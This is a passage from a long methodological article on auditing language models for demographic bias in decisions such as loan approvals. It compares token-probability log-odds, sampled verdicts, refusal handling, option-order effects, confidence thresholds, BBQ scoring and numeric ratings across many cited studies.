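Tamkin and colleagues had a language model draft questions about decisions, such as whether to grant a visa or approve a mortgage, and kept 70 of the 96 drafts. A "yes" always favoured the person the decision was about. Combining nine ages, three genders and five racial or ethnic groups gave 135 versions of each question, or 9,450 in total. A second set of questions stated the person's age but suggested race and gender through a name and pronouns.

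Tamkin and colleagues asked for a "yes" or "no" and wrote the start of the model's reply themselves, ending with "my answer would be" and an opening quotation mark. They took the log-odds of the normalised P(yes) for the next token, and then fitted a mixed-effects regression to the scores:

y = Xβ + Zu + ε

Here y is the list of log-odds scores, and X records each person's age, gender and race. The fixed effects, β, are the average effects of those characteristics across questions. Z records which question each score came from. The random effects, u, let each question differ from the average in how readily the model answers "yes" and in how much age, gender or race changes the score. The last term, ε, is the remaining variation.

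The baseline is a 60-year-old white man. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he scores 1.2 on a mortgage question, that being Black adds 0.3 on average, and that this effect is 0.1 smaller for mortgages. A 60-year-old Black man then scores 1.4, and the normalised P(yes) rises from 0.77 to 0.80. Tamkin and colleagues got very similar estimates without the regression by subtracting the baseline's average score from each group's.

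Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group over the baseline, and gave lower scores to people over 60. When names replaced the stated race and gender, these advantages shrank, and the advantage for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Part of the change may be because some names were weak signals of race. Human raters matched only 58% of the Black names to the intended race, compared with all of the white and Asian names.

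Auditors like the score because a single request gives a precise number. In the loan example, the sampled approval rates for Emily Becker and Lakisha Washington differ by about 6 points. Measuring that gap with a standard error of 2 points would take about 1,200 usable replies under each name, but reading it from the token probabilities takes one request per name.

Some repetition of prompts is still sensible because token probabilities can change between runs. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT graded the same research twice on a scale from 1 to 4. It gave grade 3 a probability of 90% and grade 4 a probability of 10% the first time, then 82% and 18% the second time. The log-odds of a 3 against a 4 fell from 2.2 to 1.5, a change nearly three times as large as the contrast of −0.24 in the loan example. The two replies also had slightly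 different formatting, and the largest changes seemed to occur when the formatting differed.

### Non-answers that normalising hides

The score also appears to have no missing data, because "yes" and "no" always have some probability, even if the model would almost never write either. In this invented example, the model gives nearly all the probability to other tokens:

| | First name | Second name |
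|---|---|---|
| P(yes) | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| P(no) | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Probability outside the two options | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| Normalised P(yes) | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Log-odds | 0.69 | 1.10 |

The audit reports an advantage of 0.41 for the second name. But if the other tokens all begin refusals, the model refuses at least 97% of requests under both names. It also writes "yes" less often for the second name, in 1.5% of replies compared with 2% for the first.

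The normalised P(yes) equals the approval rate among replies that answer "yes" or "no" at temperature 1, so it drops non-answers, just as a complete-case comparison does. If the auditor gives each profile's score equal weight, both groups keep the same mix of profiles however often the model refuses some of them, which a complete-case comparison does not guarantee. But a profile that the model almost always refuses then counts as much as one it almost always answers, even though its score describes only a few replies in a hundred.

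Auditors should report the average probability outside the options for each group, next to the log-odds:

outside probability = 1 − P(yes) − P(no).

In the loan example, this is 2% for Emily Becker and 6% for Lakisha Washington. Tamkin and colleagues reported an average below 1% across all their requests, which is reassuring but does not rule out a difference between groups. If one of the five racial groups accounted for all of it, that group's average could be almost 5%.

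Their low refusal figure is probably due largely to the opening they wrote for the model's answer. A refusal would be an odd continuation of "my answer would be". The score therefore measures a forced choice, and a lender who sends the same question without that opening might receive many more refusals.

A high outside probability doesn't always mean refusal. The model may be about to write "Based on these figures, yes" or "Approve". The auditor can read a sample of replies to find out, or estimate the probability of refusal directly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) does this by adding up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusals. The probability of each phrase is the product of its token probabilities:

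P(phrase) = P(first token) × P(second token given the first) × …

If "I" has a probability of 0.9 and "cannot" has a probability of 0.8 after it, "I cannot" has a probability of 0.72. A list of refusal phrases for loan audits would have to leave out "No", which is a valid answer. It would also have to leave out "I cannot help" if it included "I cannot", because the probability of "I cannot" already includes the probability of the longer phrase.

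Some procedures turn non-answers into apparently valid data. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses models to simulate survey answers from different countries. Its software reads the 20 most probable first tokens, keeps the option letters, estimates any missing options from the leftover probability, and rescales the result. If it finds no usable option, it gives every option the same probability. In a loan audit with two options, approve or deny, this rule would record a model that always refused to answer as having a 50% chance of approving the loan. If the model gave one group a 90% chance of approval and refused to answer every request for the other, the audit would report a 40-point gap in approval and no refusals.

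Providers sometimes normalise the probabilities before returning them. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three "decision models", commercial systems that return a probability for each option instead of text. The probabilities always add up to one, so an auditor cannot calculate how much probability lay outside the options. One of the systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, can refuse a question, and it then returns no probabilities. The auditor can therefore see these refusals and should count them by group.

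Two of the systems, GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Jev, also round probabilities to two decimals, which makes log-odds unreliable when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. A probability of 0.98 has log-odds of 3.9 and 0.99 has 4.6, while a value rounded to 1.00 has no finite log-odds.

### When the written answer differs

Even when the model does answer, its text may not match its first-token probabilities. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the two disagreed in six open-weight models that newer versions have since replaced: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral. They asked 414 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys, each with the options in ten different orders. Each time, they compared the option letter most likely to be the first token with the answer in the text. They identified the text answers with a trained classifier,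 which was 99% accurate on test replies.

The option with the highest first-token probability differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained a large part of this. The smallest model refused about half the questions in writing, while the largest refused fewer than 10%. But considerable disagreement remained when refusals were excluded, partly because a reply can begin with a word such as "Sure" instead of an option letter. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six, but did not remove it.

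In its written responses, the smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in the moral scenarios section of MMLU, a test of factual knowledge and reasoning. Its first-token probabilities still produced an answer to each question, so an evaluator who looked only at those would not have known that the model refused.

The prompt could also affect the first token more than it affected the written answer. When the prompt contained a sample question with the answer "C", the largest Llama 2 model's first token favoured C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the model was told to begin with a single letter. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

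In their follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues compared how much first-token and written answers change when a question's wording or option order changes. On MMLU, the two answers differed 10.2% of the time for Mistral 7B, 35.3% and 51.4% for two sizes of Llama 2, and 56.8% for Gemma 7B. Written answers were more stable for the Llama and Gemma models, but not for Mistral, whose first token usually matched its written answer. Gemma tended to begin with "Answer:" and Llama 2 with a space, so the researchers also tried reading the third token for Gemma and the second for Llama 2. This helped slightly, but the written answers remained more stable.

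Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, tested newer open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. The models predicted how particular people in the US and Germany had answered political surveys. Ahnert and colleagues then changed the format of the options, using either full text or letters, in the original or reversed order, and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. They measured this with Fleiss's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

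| How they obtained the answer | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Token probabilities after a prewritten opening | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| First-token probabilities, with all other tokens blocked | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Written choice, with only valid options allowed | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, classified afterwards | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

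Written answers were much more consistent in the larger models. The prewritten opening "My answer is", which resembles the one Tamkin and colleagues used, improved little on plain first-token probabilities. Token-probability methods also produced more invalid answers, especially with reasoning models. Ahnert and colleagues advise against using these methods to simulate surveys, but note that their results may not apply to other uses.

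These results are a reason for caution about using first-token probabilities in bias audits, but they don't show that such audits are wrong. All three studies mainly examined which option ranked first, and none compared the same case under two names. If the first-token probabilities overstate "yes" by the same amount in log-odds for both names, the log-odds difference between the groups is still correct. But the auditor can't assume that the error is the same for both, particularly if refusals cause it and are more common for one group.

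### When probabilities outperform prompts

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*. They tested 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, before and after training to follow instructions. The test was whether the models could tell a plausible sentence, such as "The actor won the award", from a less plausible one, such as "The actor won the battle".

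One method added up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each sentence:

log P(sentence) = Σ log P(token i given the tokens before it).

A model was scored as correct if it gave the plausible sentence the higher total probability. Accuracy ranged from 71% to 97% across models and datasets, where chance was 50%. The other method was to ask the model which sentence was more plausible, or whether a single sentence was plausible. Falcon and MPT did no better than chance with any of these prompts.

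Mistral's results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On the hardest sentences, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" against "The boy tutored the nanny", the instruction-trained version scored 73% with sentence probabilities, 84% with one prompt and 50% with another. Sentence probabilities were therefore more reliable overall, but a well-chosen prompt could score higher.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the first token of a reply predicts the rest of it, while Kauf and colleagues tested whether the probability a model assigns to a whole sentence matches human judgements of plausibility better than its answer to a direct question does. A model can contain accurate information about what is plausible and still answer a question about it badly.

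Kauf and colleagues' result doesn't support the score used in bias audits either. For most of their prompts, they compared the probabilities of answer tokens such as "yes" and "no", or "1" and "2", rather than reading written answers. Tamkin and colleagues' score is the same kind of measurement, so it belongs with the prompting methods that did worse.

An auditor of lending bias could compare the probabilities a model assigns to "Lakisha Washington applied for a loan, and the bank approved it" and to the same sentence with "denied", then repeat the comparison for Emily Becker. A gap between the two applicants' results might show that the model predicts banks will treat them differently, perhaps because its training data describe past discrimination. It would not show that the model would recommend different decisions.

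### Spellings and option order

The log-odds also depend on which tokens the auditor counts. A model may treat "yes", "Yes" and "yes" with a space before it as separate tokens. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.32 to "yes", 0.30 to "Yes", 0.36 to "no" and 0.02 to "No". Counting only the lower-case forms gives log-odds of ln(0.32/0.36), or −0.12, which suggests a slight preference for "no". Counting all four tokens gives ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49, which suggests a preference for "yes".

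*alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) avoids this by summing the probabilities of five spellings of "True", doing the same for "False", and taking the log-odds. Synonyms are harder to cover because a model could approve a loan with "Approve", "Certainly" or many other words. Measuring the outside probability helps here too, since a low value means the chosen tokens cover nearly all the replies.

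When options have letters or appear in a list, a model may favour a letter or position regardless of the option's content. Munot gave the three decision models lists of five identical copies of a correct choice. Each copy should have received a probability of 0.20, but the average gap between the highest and lowest probabilities ranged from 17 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Two of the models, GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Liquid d1, chose the first copy in 76% to 98% of their answers.

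A constant preference for the first option cancels out when an auditor compares log-odds between names. If listing "approve" first adds 2 to the log-odds of approval under both names, the difference between the names stays the same. The preference does not cancel out when the auditor compares top answers, because the model may answer "approve" for both names when that option comes first and "deny" for both when it comes second. The preference may also vary with the name. An auditor should therefore send each file with the options in both orders and average the log-odds.

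### Models that reason first

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the first token begins the reasoning and may be a poor guide to the verdict. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested this on problems with correct answers, including school mathematics. The instruction-trained 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 gave nearly all the probability to a single first token, but its accuracy barely changed when it was forced to start with any of the 20 most probable tokens.

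An auditor can wait until the reasoning ends and then read the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Ahnert and colleagues did this with Qwen 3, and Tamkin and colleagues did something similar in tests where they asked Claude to think aloud about avoiding bias. But this gives the probability of "yes" after one particular piece of reasoning. The same request might produce different reasoning next time and lead to the opposite verdict. The overall probability is an average over all the reasoning the model might produce:

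P(yes) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(yes given that reasoning).

Estimating the score takes repeated requests, so it loses much of its advantage over sampled verdicts. The result also depends on whether the probabilities are averaged before or after they are converted to log-odds. Suppose 7 of 10 attempts end with a normalised P(yes) of 0.99 and 3 end with 0.01. The average probability is 0.70, with log-odds of 0.83. Averaging the ten log-odds instead gives 1.84, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86. The first calculation estimates how often the model would say "yes", while the second gives great weight to how close each attempt's probability is to 0 or 1.

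Auditors also need a provider that releases the probabilities. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but an audit with reasoning switched off may not describe these models' decisions when a lender leaves it on.

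An API may also return only some of the probabilities an auditor needs. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that models in the GPT-5.4 series returned the probability of the token they had written but an empty list of alternatives. One user's report is weak evidence of what OpenAI intended, but missing alternatives would limit an audit. If a model writes "yes" with a probability of 0.62 and the software returns nothing else, the auditor can't tell how the other 0.38 divides between "no" and the start of a refusal.

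Other providers have been more restrictive. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning based on fables, obtained probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o, but found no such option for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5, o3-mini or DeepSeek R1. Those models are now old, and their providers may have changed their policies.

A list of 20 tokens may also leave out one of the answers. If "yes" has a probability of 0.95 and the twentieth token 0.0001, a missing "no" has a probability of at most 0.0001. The log-odds is then at least about 9.2, but the auditor can't calculate it exactly or compare it precisely between names.

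Auditors can read every token probability in open-weight models that they run themselves. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, they must use written answers. OpenAI's guide also tells developers to remove the temperature setting for any request that uses reasoning, so auditors cannot set it to zero to make the answers more repeatable. Instead, they need to send the request several times with each name.

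## From probabilities to decisions

A shift in a model's log-odds affects a loan applicant only if it changes whether the lender approves the loan. That depends largely on how close the model already was to giving the other answer.

### One shift on three scales

Suppose that changing the name adds 0.2 to the log-odds of approval in every file. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 50% before the change, the probability rises by 5.0 percentage points. At 95% it rises by 0.9 points, and at 99% by only 0.2. For small shifts,

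change in probability ≈ p × (1 − p) × change in log-odds,

and p × (1 − p) shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The top answer changes only if the file started between 45% and 50%, just below the point where "yes" overtakes "no".

*Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), a study of medical allocation, measured how far a personal detail, such as being a caregiver, moved a model towards choosing one of two people. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest average shift in probability for this detail, but it changed its choice in only 19% of cases, compared with 81% for GPT-5-mini. DeepSeek had started further below 50% in some cases, so even a large shift often left its choice unchanged.

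Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, challenged the answers of eleven models and found that the challenges had several times more effect near the point where the answer changes. But items on which a model had been certain still accounted for about half of the largest totals. A name usually moves a model much less than a direct challenge can, so most of the decisions it changes should be borderline.

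Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) designed *BBQ*, their test of stereotypes, to score a model's answers instead of its probabilities. They accepted that an earlier test based on likelihoods would catch some biases that *BBQ* missed, but argued that likelihoods alone could not show that those biases would ever appear in a model's output.

### A constructed reversal

The three scales can even disagree about which group the model favours. In this invented example, an auditor sends two loan files under names from a reference group and from group B:

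| | P(yes), reference group | P(yes), group B | Change in log-odds | Change in probability | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested file | 52% | 47% | −0.20 | −5.0 points | yes, then no |
| Easy file | 98% | 99.3% | +1.06 | +1.3 points | yes for both |
| Average | 75% | 73.2% | +0.43 | −1.9 points | one approval lost |

On average, group B gains 0.4 in log-odds but loses 1.9 points of probability. The only decision that changes goes against group B. The log-odds average is positive because the chance of rejection on the easy file falls by about two-thirds, from 2% to 0.7%. In log-odds, that outweighs the drop from 52% to 47%. Rounding 99.3% to 99% would cut the average log-odds gain to 0.25.

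The right measure depends on how the lender uses the model. If the lender samples one verdict at temperature 1, the change in probability gives the expected loss of approvals. If it acts on the top answer, group B loses the contested loan every time. If it approves automatically only when P(yes) is at least 99%, the result reverses again, because the contested file misses that threshold under both names and the easy file meets it only for group B.

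### The cost of counting verdicts

An auditor who can't read the probabilities has to estimate them from verdicts, which takes many requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for two names on the same profiles:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Here n is the number of profiles, K is the number of verdicts per profile under each name, and δ is the gap the auditor wants to detect. The σ² terms measure how much single verdicts vary at random for a given profile, and ω² measures how much the effect of the name varies between profiles. The first factor is (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.85, for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap.

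Without pairing, the total variance of a verdict in each group replaces the terms in the second bracket. For verdict rates near 50%, this variance is 0.25 per group. Detecting a gap of 1.5 percentage points then takes 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.015², or about 17,400 single verdicts per group.

Pairing removes only the variation between profiles, and there is almost none if every profile's approval probability is near 50%. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the name has nearly the same effect on each profile, the required sample size falls by a third, to about 11,600. Asking for ten verdicts per profile reduces the number of profiles much further but hardly changes the number of requests.

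Reading the probabilities removes both σ² terms. If the name's effect has a standard deviation of 5 points across profiles, about 90 profiles are enough.

Repeated sampling is still worthwhile when probabilities are unavailable. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that randomness in the answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

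Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness but also changes what is being measured. In one of Miller's examples, a model's probabilities of giving the right answer are spread evenly between one-third and 1. Its average score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature zero, because every probability above one-half becomes a certainty. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. The case is different for a lender that runs the model at temperature zero, because its applicants receive the model's top answers.

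Auditors sometimes report a flip rate, the share of matched pairs in which the decision changes. When verdicts are sampled, many pairs differ by chance. *Instability Floors* (2026), which concerns clinical AI agents, shows that a true difference of δ in probability adds only δ² to the flip rate expected from chance, so a difference of 10 percentage points adds only 1 point. In the loan example, single usable replies for Emily Becker and Lakisha Washington would differ 48.0% of the time, compared with 47.7% for repeated requests under the same name. A flip rate no higher than chance is therefore weak evidence that the name has no effect, and the direction of the changes is much more informative.

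### Six decision models

Decision models, the kind of system Munot studied, let an auditor compare these measures on the same requests. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested six decision models: TypeSafe's closed model Jev and five open ones. Each received the 9,450 questions in which Tamkin and colleagues stated the person's age, race and gender outright, so this was not a name-substitution audit.

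For each decision, age and race, Havinga subtracted the log-odds of a "yes" for the man from the log-odds for the woman. He then averaged the differences within each decision and treated the 70 decisions as the units of analysis, because the 45 combinations of age and race within a decision are closely related.

| Model | Maker | Women minus men, log-odds | Non-binary people minus men, log-odds |
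|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | TypeSafe | +0.050 | +0.046 |
| pplx-decider | Perplexity | +0.080 | +0.210 |
| clef-flash | Cloudflare | +0.097 | +0.145 |
| granite-switch | IBM | +0.082 | +0.126 |
| Kev | Jared Palmer | +0.058 | +0.060 |
| d1 | Liquid AI | +0.018 | +0.024 |

Five models significantly favoured women, by 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds. The difference in d1 was not significant (p = 0.11 after correction for multiple tests). The largest advantage for women in probability was 1.5 points, in clef-flash. That model's log-odds shift would have added 2.4 points at a baseline of 50%, but many decisions were further from 50%, where the same shift changes the probability less. With one sampled verdict per request, 3,150 for each gender, an unpaired comparison near 50% could reliably detect only gaps of about 3.5 points or more.

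Changing a man to a woman altered between 34 and 110 of the 3,150 top answers, or 1% to 3.5%. Most of the changes were from "no" to "yes". In pplx-decider, answers changed in both directions. In d1, more changed from "yes" to "no", although the average log-odds slightly favoured women. The d1 result resembles the constructed reversal, but the effect is too small to rule out chance.

Some of Jev's changes were noise. When Havinga sent all 9,450 requests again, 135 top answers changed. At that rate, about 45 of the 3,150 pairs would differ even if gender had no effect. Havinga concludes that individual changes in Jev may be noise but that their direction is not. This is reasonable because random variation should not consistently favour women.

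Other attributes sometimes had a stronger influence than gender. The log-odds fell by about 0.32 in granite-switch and 0.18 in clef-flash between ages 20 and 100. Relative to white people, the estimated effects of race ranged from −0.012 to +0.196, and all but one were positive.

### When top answers exaggerate a preference

Top answers hid most of the shifts in that task, but they can also make a preference look much stronger than the probabilities do. Havinga showed the models eight children's phrases written to give no clue to the writer's gender, such as a misspelt sentence about volcanoes, and asked who wrote them. Clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 relative to "boy", but 89% of its top answers that named a girl or a boy were "girl".

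This amplification occurs when a preference is consistent. If a model gives "girl" a probability of 0.59 every time, the top answer is always "girl". If it gives 0.90 half the time and 0.28 the other half, the average is still 0.59, but only half of the top answers are "girl".

Pplx-decider showed a similar increase on BBQ. In one BBQ question, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model must say which of them was the secretary or answer that there is not enough information. On such ambiguous gender questions, the model gave the stereotyped person an average probability of 0.65 relative to the other person. When it named someone, it named the stereotyped person 81% of the time. But it named someone on only 43 of the 570 questions, so part of the increase may come from which questions those were.

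Counting only Jev's top answers amplified a gender gap in its moral ratings. Following a design that Fulgu and Capraro had used with GPT-4, Havinga asked how acceptable it would be, from 1 to 7, to harass a man or a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Jev rated harassing the man as more acceptable by an average of 1.69 points when its ratings were weighted by probability, and by 4.5 points when only its top answers were counted.

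A small change in probability can cause a large jump in the top answer when a model's probability is split between distant ratings. Suppose that for the woman, the model assigns a 55% probability to a rating of 1 and 45% to a rating of 6, and that these probabilities are reversed for the man. The man's mean rating is then half a point higher than the woman's (3.75 versus 3.25), while his top answer is 5 points higher (6 versus 1).

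The same preference can be missing from the top answers in other scenarios. Havinga tested four acts, from insults to torture, under five threats in each of the six models. The mean rating was higher for a male victim in all 120 combinations of act, threat and model, but the top answers showed a gap in only 85, always in the same direction. Fulgu and Capraro had reported a gap of 4.65 points in GPT-4 for a longer story. The six models' gaps for that story ranged from 0 to 0.88.

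Havinga counts the rating gap as a bias because he believes that the acceptability of harming someone should not depend on gender. People show a similar asymmetry, and he acknowledges that the data can't settle the moral question.

Offering "can't tell" as an option nearly eliminated the apparent preference for "girl". When the only options were female, male and non-binary, clef-flash chose "girl" for 85% of the phrases that gave no clue to gender, and granite-switch for 82%. When "can't tell" was available, clef-flash, Jev, Kev and d1 chose that option every time, pplx-decider 92% of the time and granite-switch 79%.

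### The confidence gate

Applications can also discard answers deliberately. TypeSafe advises developers to act only on confident answers and gives 0.5 as an example of a minimum. For k options, with p_max as the highest probability,

confidence = (k × p_max − 1) / (k − 1).

A confidence of 0.5 requires a probability of at least 75% with two options and about 67% with three. Answers below that threshold are left unused or sent to a person, so the gate deliberately creates missing data. Whether an answer is missing here depends on what the model would have said, but the auditor can still see the missing answers.

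Havinga applied this gate to the ambiguous BBQ gender questions. The table counts answers that named a person, which he calls committed answers:

| Model | Committed answers | Stereotyped share | Answers kept by the gate | Stereotyped share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| granite-switch | 347 | 0.76 | 212 | 0.85 |
| clef-flash | 190 | 0.76 | 79 | 0.85 |
| pplx-decider | 43 | 0.81 | 16 | 1.00 |
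| d1 | 124 | 0.72 | 30 | 0.67 |

Jev never named a person, and none of Kev's committed answers passed the gate. In granite-switch, the gate kept about 180 of 264 stereotyped answers (68%) but only about 32 of the 83 others (39%). This reduced the number of stereotyped answers but raised their share of the answers that remained. An auditor who examined only the answers the application used would find stronger stereotyping than in the model's answers overall, while one who counted stereotyped answers per question would find an improvement.

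Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found a related problem in older image and text classifiers. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, discarding the least confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. The gap between the two groups therefore grew from 12 points to 20. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes such effects to models being less certain about under-represented groups, whose cases then go to a person more often.

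In the decision task, the gate would remove almost every direct conflict between a "yes" for one gender and a "no" for the other, because only one of the pairs whose top answer changed had both answers above the minimum. But a gate also creates new points where treatment can differ. If P(yes) is 76% for a woman and 74% for an otherwise identical man, her application passes automatically and his goes to a loan officer. Their top answers are the same, so a count of changed top answers would not include this pair.

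### The BBQ ambiguity score

BBQ's standard score for ambiguous questions combines how often a model commits with which way it leans. Parrish and colleagues define it as

s_AMB = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped share of committed answers − 1).

The correct answer to an ambiguous question is always some version of "unknown", so 1 − accuracy is the share of questions on which the model names a person. The other factor ranges from −1, when every answer that names a person goes against the stereotype, to +1, when every such answer follows it.

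Multiplying the two gives the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of counter-stereotyped ones, divided by the number of ambiguous questions. *MBBQ* (2024), a multilingual version of the test, calculates its score this way directly. Parrish and colleagues included the first factor because biased answers do more harm when they are more frequent, so the score is a sensible measure of how many extra stereotyped answers users would see.

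The score is a poor measure of direction. In Havinga's results, pplx-decider named a person in 8% of the ambiguous gender questions and chose the stereotyped person in 81% of those answers, for a score of +0.05. Kev named a person in 13% and chose the stereotyped person in 59% of those answers, for a score of +0.02. The scores are similar, although pplx-decider leaned strongly towards the stereotype and Kev's lean was compatible with chance. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that always answers "unknown" scores zero, regardless of whom it would choose if it had to name someone.

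A model can also score near zero by guessing. Manduru and Domeniconi (2025), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, tested nine models with up to about 4 billion parameters and found that most scores lay within 15 points of zero on a scale from −100 to 100. But the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had an F1 score below 9% on ambiguous questions about age and nationality, so it hardly ever recognised that the text gave no answer. Manduru and Domeniconi call such cases "vacuous neutrality" and report how often a model answers "unknown" separately from which person it names.

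The confidence gate shows why the two parts need separate figures. If answers that fail the gate count as "unknown", granite-switch's score appears to improve, falling from about 0.32 to 0.26, but the stereotyped share of its committed answers rises from 0.76 to 0.85.

### Reading a model as its application does

Havinga advises auditors to interpret a decision model's output as its application does, using the same threshold, model and version, and to test several wordings and option orders. His results support this advice. Granite-switch named a person in 61% of the ambiguous gender questions through its decision interface and in 9% through its text interface. Jev 1.13 answered "non-binary" for 66% of the phrases that contained no clue, and Jev 1.14 did so for 47%. Applications that requested the latest version received this change automatically. JEV-9B, an open model that its maker says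 was trained to imitate Jev 1.13, answered "girl" for 94% of those phrases, compared with 23% for Jev 1.13.

*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), a protocol for auditing the same kind of model, supports the advice about option order. On one BBQ question, a model called Laya chose option A with a probability of 0.83 when A was "poor people" and 0.84 when A was "rich people". Either order alone would have suggested a confident opinion about one group. Option order never changed clef-flash's choices in Havinga's checks, but it changed them on 3.2% to 7.0% of BBQ questions in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*. The questions or the software may explain the difference.

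However, the number of changed decisions depends on the cases as well as the model. An upward shift of 0.1 in log-odds changes the top answer only for files where the model's initial probability is between 47.5% and 50%. If 2% of an auditor's files fall in that range but 10% of a lender's do, the lender's rate of changed decisions will be five times the auditor's. An audit can therefore use the application's threshold and still give the wrong rate if its files are unrepresentative. Small audits also have the problem of finding few changed decisions, only about two to seven in 200 pairs at the rates Havinga found.

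Havinga's own figures have this limitation, because he tested no deployed system and the 70 decisions are not a sample of real applications. He used one fixed question for all of them and did not test names. He also limited P(yes) to between 0.005 and 0.995 before computing log-odds, which understates differences when a model is almost certain. The two largest open models ran at reduced precision. The results on amplification and the gate come from stereotype questions, moral dilemmas and eight phrases that nobody else had checked for gender clues, so they show what effects thresholds can have, but not how much thresholds change lending decisions.

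His advice is right about which outcome matters to applicants, but an auditor who records only the top answer loses information the lender may need later. Where probabilities are available, the auditor can save them and calculate decisions at the lender's current threshold and nearby ones without sending more requests. The log-odds can then show a small but consistent preference before a change in the threshold or the mix of applicants turns it into more rejections.

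## Numeric ratings against yes-or-no decisions

An employer or lender may prefer scores to yes-or-no decisions because it can rank applicants by score and set its own cut-off. Scores can also show auditors an effect too small to change a decision. But the two measures can conflict, as in the loan example, where Lakisha Washington did slightly better than Emily Becker on the 1–5 rating but worse on the yes-or-no decision. Some conflicts come from the way rating scales work, and others arise because the two prompts contain different questions.

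### What a written score adds and distorts

Suppose a lender approves every application that a model scores at 60 or more out of 100. Changing the applicant's name lowers one application's score from 82 to 78. The lender approves the loan either way, so only an audit of scores would detect the four-point penalty. That penalty could lead to a rejection if the lender later raised its cut-off to 80.

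A scale can have less resolution than it appears to. If a model writes only multiples of five, it uses just 21 values on a 0–100 scale. A name that would otherwise lower every score by 2 points then leaves about 60% of scores unchanged and lowers the other 40% by 5. The average change over many varied files is still close to −2, but an audit of three or four files could easily report 0 or −5. When scores cluster on a few values, some cut-offs also matter far more than others. If 30% of applicants score exactly 75, raising the cut-off from 75 to 76 rejects all of them, while raising it from 71 to 75 rejects no additional applicants.

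If a model already gives an application 5 out of 5 under one name, it can't show a preference for another name by rating the same file higher. Averages also treat every step as equal, so moving from 3 to 4 adds as much to a mean as moving from 4 to 5. But for an employer who interviews everyone rated 4 or above, only the move from 3 to 4 changes the decision. The score alone doesn't show what cutoff the model would use if it had to make a yes-or-no decision.

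### One written number or the whole distribution

At temperature zero, an auditor gets one number for each file and name. An auditor who can read token probabilities can instead average over every point on the scale:

expected rating = Σ k × P(k) / Σ P(k)

Here k runs over the permitted ratings, and P(k) is the probability that the model writes k. In the loan example, the model rates Emily Becker 3 with a probability of 35% and 4 with a probability of 65%. For Lakisha Washington, the probabilities are 30% and 70%. The expected ratings are 3.65 and 3.70, but at temperature zero the model writes 4 under both names, which hides the gap of 0.05. Sampling can reveal the gap, but by the formula for unpaired samples, an auditor would need about 1,400 ratings under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

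The single number can also exaggerate a gap, as Havinga found with Jev's moral ratings.

Calculating an expected rating by dividing by Σ P(k) discards the probability of a refusal, just as the normalised P(yes) does. Some models process "72" as two tokens, so the auditor has to multiply the probability of "7" by the probability that "2" follows. The expected rating can also be one the model never gives. For example, a model that writes 1 half the time and 7 the other half has an expected rating of 4. It is therefore better to save the whole distribution, because the auditor can then calculate both the mean and the probability of reaching any cut-off.

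### A higher mean with fewer candidates selected

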